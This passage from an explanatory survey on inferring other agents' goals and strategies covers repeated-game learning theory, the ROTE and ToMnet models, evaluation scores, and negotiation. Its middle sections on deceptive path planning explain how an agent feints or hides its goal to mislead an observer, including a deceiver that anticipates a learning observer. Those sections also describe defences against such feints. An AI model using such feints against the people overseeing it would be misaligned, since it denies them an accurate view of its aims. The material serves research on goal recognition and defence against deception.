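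Yu and colleagues also tested an agent from QMIX, a method that trains a whole team together. It won 61.0 per cent of battles with the matching partners and 21.6 per cent with the mixed ones. But this agent hadn't practised with a variety of partners, so the comparison partly shows the benefit of varied practice. The comparisons with LIAM and the action predictor are better evidence that inferring subgoals helps.

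OMG's success also depended on which states it treated as subgoals, because the conservative version, which also predicted subgoals, did only about as well as an agent with no model of its partners. The reported results are averages over 100 games of further training, during which the agents could adjust to their new partners, so they don't show how well OMG would do in its first game with a stranger.

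In a simpler food-gathering game, Yu and colleagues checked how often the inferred states actually occurred later in the game. The hit rate rose during training but stayed below about 0.16. This doesn't prove that the predictions were bad, because the measure counts each correctly predicted state only once and divides by the number of states in the game. If a game had ten states and OMG correctly predicted the last one at every step, it would score only 0.1. But the low rate also provides little evidence that OMG could predict where its partner was going.

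Other evidence on new opponents is mixed. Petran and Edelkamp's heatmap agent trained against a greedy forager and still had an advantage against a random one, but OMG did worse than an agent with no opponent model in one of Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues' games. The unfamiliar partners in Yu and colleagues' tests also had fixed strategies, so those results don't cover agents that adapt to the observer.

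### Behaviour written as short programs

A driver who sees someone step onto a crossing can expect them to walk to the other side without knowing where they are going. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts like this one, and that an observer can often predict it without inferring beliefs or goals. Their system, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), describes an agent's behaviour as a short computer program. It works like this:

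1. A language model reads a record of what the agent saw and did, and writes many short Python programs that might explain it.
2. Each program picks one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others, to allow for mistakes.
3. ROTE uses Bayes' rule to weigh the programs by how well they fit the record, as with a library of strategies.
4. It can replace programs that fit badly with new ones.
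5. It runs the most probable programs and averages their predictions according to their weights.

"Always goes east", with its 5 per cent chance of a slip, is a very simple program of this kind. The language model writes the library after seeing what the agent did, so nobody has to prepare it in advance. Jha and colleagues ask it for concise code, on the principle that the shortest program that explains the data is likely to predict best.

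In the main tests, ROTE predicted agents' actions more accurately than three other methods. The first was behaviour cloning, in which a neural network learns to copy the actions in recorded examples. The second was AutoToM, which infers goals and beliefs with the help of a language model. The third used a language model to predict the next action directly. The agents moved around a grid with walls and coloured blocks, controlled by ten handwritten programs that ROTE didn't have access to. Some agents patrolled in a pattern, while others searched for all the green blocks.

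To test transfer, Jha and colleagues let each method observe an agent for 20 steps, then moved the agent to a different grid and had the method predict its next ten actions. ROTE used the programs it had already written, with the same weights. Its accuracy fell on the new grid, but it was still more accurate than the other methods by a statistically significant margin.

A strategy written as a program can carry over to a new situation because it doesn't have to refer to particular cells. "Follow the wall anticlockwise" applies in any room with walls, and "step towards the red coin" would send the walker north after the swap. The table that recorded moves towards the coin carries over for the same reason. This could explain why the comparison between ROTE, which infers strategies, and AutoToM, which infers goals, seems to contradict the argument that goals transfer better than strategies.

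A program may still fail where a planner would succeed. If the red coin were back in the east and a barrier stood between the second and third cells of the bottom row, a walker following "step towards the red coin" would get stuck at the barrier. A goal model would predict a detour. A longer program could search for a route around the barrier, as the block-collecting agents do. It would still count as a strategy, but it would contain both a goal and a planner, so it would predict the detour for the same reason as the goal model.

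The transfer test also suited ROTE well. The agents followed short programs, as ROTE assumes, and they followed the same programs in both grids. ROTE was not compared with an inverse planner that had a hand-built model of the grid and a list of goals. AutoToM got its hypotheses and probabilities from language models with 8 to 16 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The result shows that programs can transfer, but it is weak evidence that goals transfer badly.

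Jha and colleagues also recorded ten people as they acted out the same ten scripts on the grid. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a recording and predicted the next five actions. ROTE was about as accurate as these people on average and more accurate than the other methods. However, the recorded people were trying to follow instructions, so the experiment tested how well ROTE predicts human movements more than how well it predicts people pursuing their own aims.

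The averages also hide differences between tasks. ROTE did better than people on repetitive patterns, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, but people did better when the agent was patrolling the grid clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. To predict what someone moving blocks will do, an observer has to consider where the remaining blocks are and which one the person is likely to fetch next. Jha and colleagues think a more capable language model might close this gap.

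Jha and colleagues also tried ROTE in a household simulator where language models controlled agents doing chores such as finding a plate and cleaning it. ROTE again beat the other methods, but it only had to predict the last action of each task, from 19 high-level options. Accuracy fell significantly when the programs had to be strict finite state controllers. In the block world, the strict form worked as well as looser ones for predicting scripted agents, but a looser form worked better for people. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit complicated household tasks better, and that a future system could learn how much structure to assume for each task.

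## When the observed agent learns or hides its aim

Most of the agents discussed so far ignored the observer. Agents that respond to the observer cause different problems for the two kinds of model. If an agent learns from what the observer does, it keeps changing its strategy, so old observations become a poor guide to its next move. Goal inference may handle this better, because the agent's goal may stay the same. However, an agent that knows somebody is inferring its goal can choose actions to influence the answer, and those actions may no longer reveal the goal.

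### Two players who learn about each other

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat the same game forever and see every past move. Each player knows its own payoffs and starts with beliefs about which strategies the others might be using. It updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response to them.

A strategy specifies what to do after every possible history of play, so "count the other player's moves and play a best response" is a single strategy, even though the moves it produces keep changing. A player can therefore predict a learner by working out how it learns.

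Kalai and Lehrer's result holds if the players' beliefs contain what they called a grain of truth:

P(π\*) > 0

Here π\* is the opponent's actual strategy, and P is the player's prior. If every player meets this condition, their predictions of future play become accurate, and they end up playing as they would in an equilibrium of the repeated game. The survey *Belief Learning* shows that it is also enough to meet a weaker condition, that a player doesn't rule out any course of play that could actually happen.

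The prior can be tiny because Bayesian updating limits the total error. If w is the prior probability of the true strategy, and Dₜ is the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities in round t, then

E[D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …] ≤ log(1/w)

For w = 0.001, the limit is about 6.9. The earlier card player raised in 60 per cent of hands while the observer expected 80 per cent, so each hand adds about 0.105 to the total. On average, the observer can make an error of that size in at most about 66 hands.

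In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. The best response is a strategy of the same kind, so beliefs that cover all these strategies contain a grain of truth. According to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), either both players then cooperate forever, or at some point both start defecting and never stop.

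Kalai and Lehrer's players infer strategies and don't need to know each other's payoffs, so the result supports strategy inference when the true strategy is among the hypotheses. But the predictions become accurate only for the play that actually occurs. *Belief Learning* points out that a player may stay badly wrong forever about how its opponent would respond to a move it never tries. The rangers faced the same problem when they considered a patrol they hadn't tried.

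### Why predicting well can conflict with playing well

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed how hard it can be to include the true strategy. He first points out that no prediction rule works against every opponent. Suppose an opponent goes left whenever the rule gives left a probability of one half or less, and goes right otherwise. The rule's predicted probability is then off by at least 0.5 in every round.

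Since no player can prepare for every strategy, Nachbar considers players who each prepare for a reasonable set, such as all strategies that depend only on the last three rounds. The set shouldn't depend on the payoffs or favour either player, and it should include trivial variations, such as the same strategy with left and right swapped. Ideally, players using strategies from the set would learn to predict each other, and each would find a best response within the set. Nachbar proves that in many games, no beliefs allow both.

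One such game is matching pennies. Each player puts down a coin, and A wins a dollar from B if the coins match, while B wins a dollar from A if they differ. Suppose A's best response is a deterministic strategy from the set. The set then also contains a strategy for B that beats it in every round, although A could have broken even on average by tossing the coin. A would choose its strategy only if it was so sure it wouldn't meet this opponent that it could never learn to predict the opponent's play. Randomising doesn't avoid the problem, because if a random mixture is a best response, so is each strategy in the mixture.

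Fictitious play illustrates the conflict. Suppose each player assumes the other plays heads with some fixed probability, and B has played heads in six of ten rounds. A expects heads with probability of about 0.6 and therefore plays heads for certain. B reasons the same way about A, so B's next move is also certain. A's forecast is wrong by 0.4 if B plays heads and by 0.6 if B plays tails. More rounds don't fix this, because neither player follows a fixed probability.

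Nachbar's theorem shows that being open-minded doesn't guarantee that players will learn to predict each other, though they may still do so. For strategy inference, it suggests that a library of simple strategies may leave out the one a capable opponent uses, because the best response to a prediction of simple play can be more complicated than anything in the library. *Belief Learning* gives the example of players who each expect an opponent with a memory of k rounds but whose own best response needs a longer memory. A goal model doesn't need this library, but its planner still has to account for what the opponent expects the observer to do.

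*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* constructs a very large class of strategies that contains best responses to beliefs about the class. The players rely on a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. A real computer can only approximate the oracle, by making guesses that eventually become right. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), such constructions avoid the contradiction because the class may not include the best responses that don't use randomness. A player with a grain of truth may still not learn to act optimally in an unknown environment with other agents (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016).

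### When the players don't know each other's payoffs

Jordan (1991) modeled players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs instead of each other's strategies. Each player knows only its own payoffs, which are drawn from a known distribution, as with Harsanyi's types. Everyone also knows how a player with given payoffs would play, so players can infer each other's payoffs from the moves they observe. This is goal inference with a known planner. Jordan showed that the players' beliefs about play converge to an equilibrium of the game with the real payoffs.

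The players' actual strategies may not converge in the same way. Nyarko (1998), in *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder*, explains why with two versions of matching pennies. In one, each player tosses a coin before every move. In the other, each player receives an endless list of coin tosses before the game and follows it. Opponents can't see the list, so they expect heads half the time in both versions, and these beliefs form an equilibrium. But a player following a list never randomises during the game, so its actual strategy isn't part of an equilibrium. Nyarko argues that researchers should look for equilibrium in beliefs, because the "true" strategy depends on whether they count the list as part of the player's type.

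Jordan's result is encouraging for goal inference, but a player who keeps learning about its opponent's payoffs can have sensible beliefs about play and still never learn enough to predict the next move.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, showed that this problem can be permanent. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner a prize. B buys A an ice cream if both coins show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. A buys B a coke if only A's coin shows heads and a bag of chips if only B's does. Neither player knows how much the other likes these prizes.

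Suppose A expects tails and therefore plays tails. If B predicts this, she plays heads, so A's prediction was wrong. The same happens with every pair of definite moves, so both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. A perfectly rational player randomises only if both moves are worth exactly the same to her. Say B loses 1 when she has to buy something, gains 1 from the chips and gains 1.2 from the coke. If she expects A to play heads with probability p, then

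value of heads = −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p

value of tails = 1.2p − (1 − p) = 2.2p − 1

B is indifferent between heads and tails only if her forecast p is exactly 10/21, or about 0.476. If it is 0.48, she plays tails for certain. Her forecast depends on past moves, and only a finite number of histories are possible by any given round, so she has only a finite number of possible forecasts. Because her tastes can take any value in a continuous range, the probability that one of those forecasts exactly matches her point of indifference is zero.

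This argument applies to players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players with any degree of patience, in two-player zero-sum games where every equilibrium requires randomising over all the moves. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs and players learn only from observed actions, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other. That player's average squared prediction error doesn't shrink to zero, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

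Noguchi (2006), in *Bayesian Learning with Bounded Rationality*, replies that this depends on perfect rationality. In the example, a forecast of 0.48 makes tails worth only 0.016 more to B than heads. If B chose by softmax with β = 10, she would play tails with probability 0.54, so a forecast of one half would be nearly right. Noguchi constructs prior beliefs that let players who optimise smoothly and approximately learn to play close to an equilibrium in any infinitely repeated game where everyone sees past moves. Nachbar's theorem still holds for approximate optimisers, but Noguchi shows that it doesn't prevent this kind of convergence.

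In games like matching pennies, neither inferring the goal nor inferring the strategy guarantees good predictions of an exact optimiser. An observer can't learn the optimiser's payoffs precisely enough from its past moves to predict when it will switch. Counting those moves can give the right long-run averages, as in fictitious play, but can still keep getting the next move wrong. Players who know that each prize is a dollar avoid this problem because they can both work out that the equilibrium is to play heads half the time.

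### Agents that know somebody is watching

An agent may also respond to the observer's attempt to infer its goal. Kautz distinguishes "keyhole" recognition, in which the agent ignores the observer, from "intended" recognition, in which the agent helps the observer. Masters and Vered also list deception, in which the agent hides its goal or suggests a different one.

To compare them, put the walker on a larger grid with nine columns and five rows. It starts in the middle of the western edge, with the red coin in the north-east corner and the blue coin in the south-east corner. Both coins are ten steps away. A simple goal model judges the walker by its current cell n:

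P(g | n) ∝ exp(−[d(n, g) − d(s, g)])

Here s is the starting cell and d is the shortest distance between two cells. If the observer starts with even odds, its belief in red depends only on the walker's row:

| Row | Northernmost | Second | Middle | Fourth | Southernmost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in red | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

A walker that wants red and doesn't care who is watching might go east first, which gives the observer no information about its goal. One that wants to be understood can go north first, which takes no extra steps here. This makes its behaviour legible, meaning that an observer can recognise its goal early.

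Behaviour that makes a goal easy to recognise isn't always efficient. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* reports experiments by Berkovitz in which people often recognised a goal quickly from movements that were far from optimal, and took longer with optimal ones. An observer that expects only efficient movement could mistake a partner's helpful exaggeration for poor planning.

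### How a feint misleads a goal model

In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina call a step deceptive if the observer considers some other goal at least as likely as the real one. An agent can deceive the observer through "dissimulation", which hides the real goal, or "simulation", which suggests a false one. The last deceptive point is the place on the agent's route after which the real goal always looks most likely.

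They also derived how close to its goal an agent can get before this happens. Let a be the distance from the start to the real goal, b the distance from the start to the false goal, and c the distance between the two goals. Suppose the goals look equally likely at a point on the shortest path between them, at distance r from the real one. Then r − a = (c − r) − b, which gives

r = (c + a − b) / 2

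On the walker's grid, r = (4 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 2, so the walker can hide its aim until it is two steps from the red coin. Here are two ways to do it:

| Method | Route | Steps | Lowest belief in red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimulation | 8 east, 2 north | 10 | 0.50 |
| Simulation | 2 south, 7 east, 2 north, 1 east, 2 north | 14 | 0.02 |

The first route is as short as any route that doesn't hide the goal. The second takes four extra steps but makes the observer almost certain of the wrong coin.

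While the walker heads east along the southernmost row, the misled observer predicts its moves well. With softmax choice and β at 1, a walker that wants blue goes east from the middle of this row with probability 0.79, so the observer expects east with probability 0.78. An observer who knew that the walker wanted red, but assumed it wasn't hiding anything, would give east a probability of only 0.47, because going north first is an equally short route to red. Assuming the wrong goal gives better predictions for these steps because the walker is behaving exactly as if it wanted blue.

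The misled observer's predictions fail when the walker turns north, a move it gave a probability of 0.11. A strategy model that always predicts the walker will repeat its last move would be right for 9 of the 13 moves after the first, without inferring which coin the walker wants. That would be enough for someone who only wants to avoid bumping into the walker, but not for a guard who must decide which coin to protect.

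Masters and Sardina tested four ways of planning deceptive routes on 50 problems based on video-game maps. The shortest paths had an average length of 215.9. Routes that went all the way to a false goal first averaged 375.2, while routes from a search that avoided every revealing step averaged only 248.7. Both methods kept the real goal hidden at every point checked before the theoretical limit. Halfway to that limit, even the shortest paths were deceptive in 40 per cent of cases, so an agent may hide its goal without trying.

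### Defences against deception

The observer in these tests was naive, meaning that it didn't expect deception. It could add deception as a hypothesis, much as the observer in the coin-swapping example added habit. Suppose one walker in five feints towards the wrong coin. After two steps south, the belief in red is

0.8 × 0.018 + 0.2 × 0.982 = 0.21

A naive observer's belief would be 0.02. If half of all walkers feint, the belief stays at 0.5, and the observer learns nothing about the goal from the steps.

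An observer can also become less confident about an agent's goal when the agent's behaviour looks inefficient. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) measures how irrational the agent seems and adjusts the goal probabilities accordingly. On the walker's grid, this would help only after the turn north, because the feint begins as a shortest route to blue. It wouldn't expose the dissimulating walker, who never takes an extra step. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes looking for anomalies in the behaviour of an agent that may reason more levels deep than the observer.

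Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, suggest hedging instead of trusting the most likely goal. In their game, a defender can send one unit of protection to either goal for each unit of distance the attacker travels, and can't move it later. The defender sends protection to the likelier goal with probability

(new progress towards the likelier goal) / (length of the step)

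New progress means getting closer than the attacker has been before. If the goals start out equally likely, the defender can treat either as the likelier one. With red in that role, these are the units protecting the coin that the walker really wants:

| Walker | Steps | Defender follows the goal estimate | Defender hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants red, feints south first | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Wants red, goes east and then north | 10 | 10 | 10 |
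| Wants blue, goes east and then south | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Wants blue, goes south and then east | 10 | 10 | 4 |

The defender that follows the estimate chooses red when the odds are even. Hedging guarantees ten units for the red coin, the same as if the defender had known the goal, so the walker gains nothing by feinting. But hedging does worse against a walker that heads openly for blue.

Rostobaya and colleagues proved that this rule is part of an equilibrium, in which the attacker mixes its routes to keep the defender uncertain. On a ten-by-ten grid with obstacles and prior odds of 60 to 40, hedging placed 11.4 units at the true goal on average, compared with 11 for a defender that followed a naive goal estimate. The difference was small because the naive defender did much better against attackers who wanted the less likely goal, which partly offset its much worse results against the others.

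An observer that sees the same agent repeatedly can learn how it deceives. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, trained a neural network to recognise goals from honest routes and then let it learn from 400 deceptive trips. On each trip, the network saw roughly the first half of the route, guessed among five goals, and then learned the real one. It soon learned to identify the real goals of planners that kept using much the same deceptive route. If a planner always feints south before going to the red goal, going south becomes evidence that it is heading for red. The observer can learn this link without assuming that the planner is efficient or honest.

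The deceiver can adapt too. One version changed its strategy after every trip, but it only responded to what the observer had already learned, so it fell behind. The method that Cao, Xu and colleagues propose also learns how the observer's predictions change over several trips and tries to anticipate them. It kept the observer's belief in the real goal lowest throughout. In a second test, pirates used the observer's guesses to chase the agent. They caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the increase was slowest for the anticipating one. This deceiver saw the observer's probabilities after each trip, which a real one might not be able to do.

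The observer may also be able to change the surroundings so that the agent has to reveal its goal sooner. *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* looks for the fewest changes that will do this. On the walker's grid, a wall along the middle row, with a gap only at the western edge, would force an efficient walker to choose north or south on its first step. Masters and Sardina point out that such changes can also help a deceiver, because it can start suggesting a false goal earlier. With this wall, though, a walker that feinted by going two steps south and seven east would have to return to the gap, and would need 28 steps to reach the red coin instead of 10. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) extends this kind of design to agents that take inefficient routes, whether on purpose or by mistake.

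## How to test a model of another agent and read what it has learned

The observer that fell for the walker's feint named the wrong coin but still predicted most of the walker's steps. Whether its model was any good depends on the score. Researchers use three:

- how often the observer names the right goal, and how early
- how well it predicts the other agent's actions
- how much reward it earns by acting on its model

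Even a single score can mislead if it ignores ties or confidence. An observer that rates 20 candidate goals as equally likely always has the true one among its top-rated goals, so a score for naming goals should account for ties. A percentage of correct predictions ignores confidence. Suppose a walker can go east or north, and two observers predict east, one with probability 0.51 and the other with 0.99. The percentage gives both observers the same score whichever way the walker goes. By contrast, if the walker goes north, the logarithmic penalty from LIAM's training is 0.71 for the first observer and 4.6 for the second.

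### When the scores disagree

Suppose a walker enters a corridor, takes eight steps east, and then turns north to a red coin or south to a blue one, each two steps away. Each coin is behind its own door. The observer can open one door, must choose by the walker's fourth step, and earns a reward of 1 if the walker gets the coin it wants. Half of all walkers want the red coin, and each walker wears a badge in the colour of the coin it wants.

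| Observer | Names the right goal | Moves predicted (of the last nine) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects each move to repeat the last one, and picks a door at random | Names none | 8 | 0.5 |
| Ignores the badge, waits for the turn, and picks a door at random | Always, from the ninth move | 8.5 on average | 0.5 |
| Reads the badge, but expects the walker to turn at once | Always, from the start | 2 | 1 |
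| Reads the badge and knows the corridor, but always opens the red door | Always, from the start | 9 | 0.5 |

The third observer makes the worst predictions but earns the most, because the right door depends only on the colour. The second names every goal correctly, but too late to open the right door. The fourth doesn't use its model, although the model is perfect.

Language models have failed in much the same way as the fourth observer. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had several play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. They measured each player's regret, which is the reward it missed by not playing the best response:

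regret = Σₜ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the player's reward in round t, and r\*ₜ is what the best response would have earned. They also asked each language model to predict the opponent's moves, and calculated the regret of a player that always chose the best response to those predictions. Comparing the two regrets shows whether a player loses because it predicts badly or because it doesn't act on its predictions.

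| Player | Moves predicted | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner that keeps a table | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |

A player that chose at random would have a regret of 1 per round, so LLaMA-2 70B gained almost nothing from knowing what its opponent would do.

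*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in newer models. The researchers gave teams of agents household tasks in which each agent sees only part of the house and can send few messages. For example, one agent might put a bowl on a table, and another that can't see the table has to find out that the bowl is there. At the end, the researchers asked each agent what the others knew. On the harder of two sets of tasks, none of the seven models succeeded in all three attempts at any task, although they answered 45.0 per cent of the questions correctly on average.

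That comparison exaggerates the gap because one figure requires three successes in a row and the other is an average over single attempts. On single attempts at the hard tasks, Gemini Pro completed 6.7 per cent of the tasks and answered 63.3 per cent of the questions. Juneja and colleagues also generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that other recent models had failed, so low completion rates were likely. On the standard set, Gemini Pro completed 39.2 per cent of the tasks but answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions, which is possible because a team can put every object in the right place without each member knowing what the others know.

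Reward is also a weak test in games where one reply works well against every opponent. Riemer and colleagues suggest checking for this by taking the best response to one randomly chosen opponent, playing it against another, and measuring the regret. In rock-paper-scissors against opponents that never change their move, the regret is 1 per round. In a game where the regret is close to 0, a player can earn a high reward without any model of its opponent. Some models also have a purpose other than reward. Albrecht and Stone mention tutoring programs that model a chess player to point out weaknesses in the player's game, so the test there is whether the model describes the player accurately.

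### Negotiation as a test field

Researchers who build negotiating programs have long treated goals and strategies as separate targets. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, distinguish models of what the other side wants from models of what it will do. What it wants is usually a weighted sum over the issues on the table:

u(ω) = Σᵢ wᵢ eᵢ(ωᵢ)

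In this formula, ω is a possible deal, ωᵢ is the deal's term for issue i, eᵢ scores that term, and wᵢ is the weight of the issue. Someone buying a used car might give price a weight of 0.5, delivery date 0.3 and warranty 0.2.

What the buyer will do depends on a bidding strategy. In a common family of strategies, the buyer decides at each moment how good a deal to ask for. In the simplest case, the target is

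u(t) = 1 − t^(1/e)

where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, and e sets how readily the buyer gives way. Halfway through, a buyer with e = 0.5 still asks for a deal worth 0.75 to it, while one with e = 2 has come down to 0.29. Both buyers may want exactly the same things.

The seller sees only the bids. If the buyer drops its demand for a warranty and asks for earlier delivery, the seller can't tell whether this is a concession without knowing how much the buyer cares about each. Baarslag and colleagues therefore consider predicting the strategy harder than estimating the preferences, because the prediction depends on the estimate. *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies* (2021) gives some evidence for this. It describes a program that learned to recognise strategies from opponents with one set of preferences and then faced opponents with another.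 The program was less accurate than when it could estimate the preferences. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a negotiating agent that models the opponent's preferences and strategy separately, and estimates the preferences from how often the opponent asks for each option.

Different accuracy measures suit different targets. For the weights, Baarslag and colleagues recommend the ordinary geometric distance between the true and estimated lists. Another measure counts the pairs of issues that the estimate puts in the wrong order. The two can disagree about the car buyer:

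| | Price | Delivery | Warranty | Distance from the truth | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | | |
| Estimate A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Estimate B | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 1 |

The estimates are equally good when measured by distance, but a seller who relied on B might offer a longer warranty when the buyer would prefer an earlier delivery.

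Baarslag and colleagues recommend testing a model of a bidding strategy by the mean squared difference between predicted and actual bids, which gives large errors extra weight. For estimates of the lowest value the other side would accept, they recommend a signed error, because an estimate that is too low can lead to no deal.

They list the measures of performance separately, including the agent's average utility, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, the time taken, and the distance to the Pareto frontier. The frontier is the set of deals where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. The share of negotiations that end in a deal can mislead on its own, since an agent that accepts every offer would score 100 per cent.

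Baarslag and colleagues advise researchers to report both a model's accuracy and the agent's performance, because a seller with a perfect estimate of the buyer's weights can still do badly by conceding too quickly, and a good bargainer can make up for a poor estimate. For the same reason, they suggest testing each model in several agents and against varied opponents. Most of the studies they surveyed used their own setting and baseline, so they couldn't say which models were best. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports both accuracy and performance, and its method improved the estimates of preferences and the share of negotiations in which every party agreed.

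### What ToMnet's embeddings contained

The programmer decides what each of a negotiator's estimated weights stands for, so their meaning is clear. The numbers in a neural network's embedding have no assigned meanings, though researchers sometimes describe them as the other agent's "intent". ToMnet, the network from which MeLIBA took its separation of character and mental state, is a good case for examining when that description is justified.

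*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet et al., 2018) describes ToMnet, a network with three parts. The first turns an agent's past episodes into a character embedding. The second turns the current episode into a mental-state embedding. The third combines both embeddings with the current situation to predict the agent's next action, which object it will eventually take, and which cells it will visit. Training improves these predictions and doesn't require the network to infer a reward function.

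In one experiment, agents moved around 11-by-11 mazes containing four coloured objects. Each agent had its own rewards for the objects, usually with one clear favourite, and took the best route given those rewards. Rabinowitz and colleagues limited ToMnet's character embedding to two numbers and plotted it for 100 agents. Agents with the same favourite object appeared close together. The favourite was also easy to read from the embedding when ToMnet had learned to predict only the next action.

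This shows that the embedding contains information about preferences, but not that ToMnet represents them as goals. The agents in this experiment differed only in their rewards, so any summary of how their behaviour differed would also sort them by favourite object. As with MeLIBA's vectors in the coin game, the embedding could equally well encode "ends its walks at the pink object" or "wants the pink object".

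Two of the paper's other experiments show how much the groups depend on the agents. In one, the agents had no goals. Each picked its moves at random, with its own fixed probabilities, and the embeddings grouped the agents by their most frequent move. In the other, some agents could see only nearby cells and had no memory. Their embeddings unexpectedly formed two clusters, one for agents that explored clockwise along the walls and one for agents that went anticlockwise. ToMnet recorded this difference in strategy in the same vector that contained the favourite object.

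Another result looks more like goal inference. Rabinowitz and colleagues heavily penalized a fifth of the agents for moving, so those agents usually took the closest object. After seeing an agent walk a long way to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange from anywhere in a new maze. After seeing an agent take a nearby green object, ToMnet often predicted that the agent would take the nearest object next time. These predictions could come from an observer that weighed movement penalties against rewards, or from one that had learned two rules of thumb about long and short walks.

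### Four tests for an embedding

A test can reveal more by changing the situation while the goal stays the same, as in the coin swap. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns the infant experiments into a test for machines. A network is shown an agent going to the same object eight times, in roughly the same place. The two objects then swap places, and the network passes if it rates a walk to the same object in its new place as less surprising than a walk to the other object in the old place. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

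Gandhi and colleagues tried three networks whose designs borrowed from ToMnet. Two scored 48.3 and 47.6 per cent, because they mostly expected the agent to go to whichever object was closer. The third scored 26.3 per cent, so it usually expected the agent to return to the old place. All three had learned their training tasks well, but in training the agents chose between two objects only when both were right beside them, and took longer walks only when there was one object. The test required the networks to combine the two. ToMnet itself had an easier task, because its test mazes were of the same kind as its training mazes. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) instead builds goals into the model from the start.

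The opposite test keeps the situation the same and changes the goal. For example, two agents stand in the same cell of the same maze but want different objects. The observer's predictions should differ wherever the two goals require different moves. Varying the agents' strategies also helps to show whether the embedding represents a given goal the same way for all of them. Rabinowitz and colleagues did something close to this with agents that could see different distances. The part of the embedding that indicated the favourite object was arranged the same way however far the agents could see. For blind agents, whose behaviour can't reveal a favourite, that part stayed near its default value. This is better evidence than the original clusters, because the same pattern appeared in agents that behaved differently.

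Such a test needs a check for leaks. In the corridor with two doors, walkers that want red and walkers that want blue behave identically for eight steps. If an embedding based only on those steps seems to reveal the colour, the information must have come from something other than the walkers' behaviour, such as a floor pattern that always appeared with red walkers.

Both of these tests compare inputs with predictions, so they don't show which part of the embedding the network uses. Researchers can find out by editing the embedding and seeing how the prediction changes. When Rabinowitz and colleagues moved the wall-followers' character embedding from the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other, the predicted route changed from anticlockwise to clockwise. The network was therefore using the information that separated the clusters, which was about the agents' strategy rather than their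 goal.

The equivalent test for a goal would replace the part of the network's representation of an agent that seems to stand for "pink" with the same part from its representation of an agent that prefers blue. In a maze the network hasn't seen, the predicted route should then lead around any walls to the blue object, while predictions about how far the agent can see should stay the same. Copying the values from a real agent is safer than inventing them or setting them to zero, which would raise the same doubt as Petran and Edelkamp's blanked heatmaps.

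Researchers also use probes, which are small classifiers that learn to read some property, such as the agent's favourite object, from the embedding. A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network, because even random weights turn different histories into different vectors. If an agent's past walks all end on pink, some trace of this will probably survive in the untrained network's output, and a probe may learn to find it. Suppose a probe names the favourite of four objects 85 per cent of the time from the trained network and 80 per cent from an untrained one. Training has then added only five points, even though 85 per cent is far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The test should also use agents that the probe hasn't seen, because otherwise it may learn to recognise individual agents and remember what each one wants.

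A network whose embedding passed all four tests could still have learned the rule "take the shortest open path to the pink object". That rule already contains a goal and a simple planner, so for most purposes it would no longer matter whether the network had inferred a goal or a strategy.

### An audit of language-model negotiators

Researchers can ask a language model directly what another agent wants, but they must also find out where the answer comes from. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for this, using 40 written negotiations over a job offer or a supply contract. Each negotiation had five issues with five options per issue. Each side had a private table that divided 100 points among the issues, and the two sides always had different top priorities. On one issue, both sides wanted the same option and only had to notice that they agreed. The researchers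 could therefore check every estimate against the true tables, and every deal against all 3,125 possible ones.

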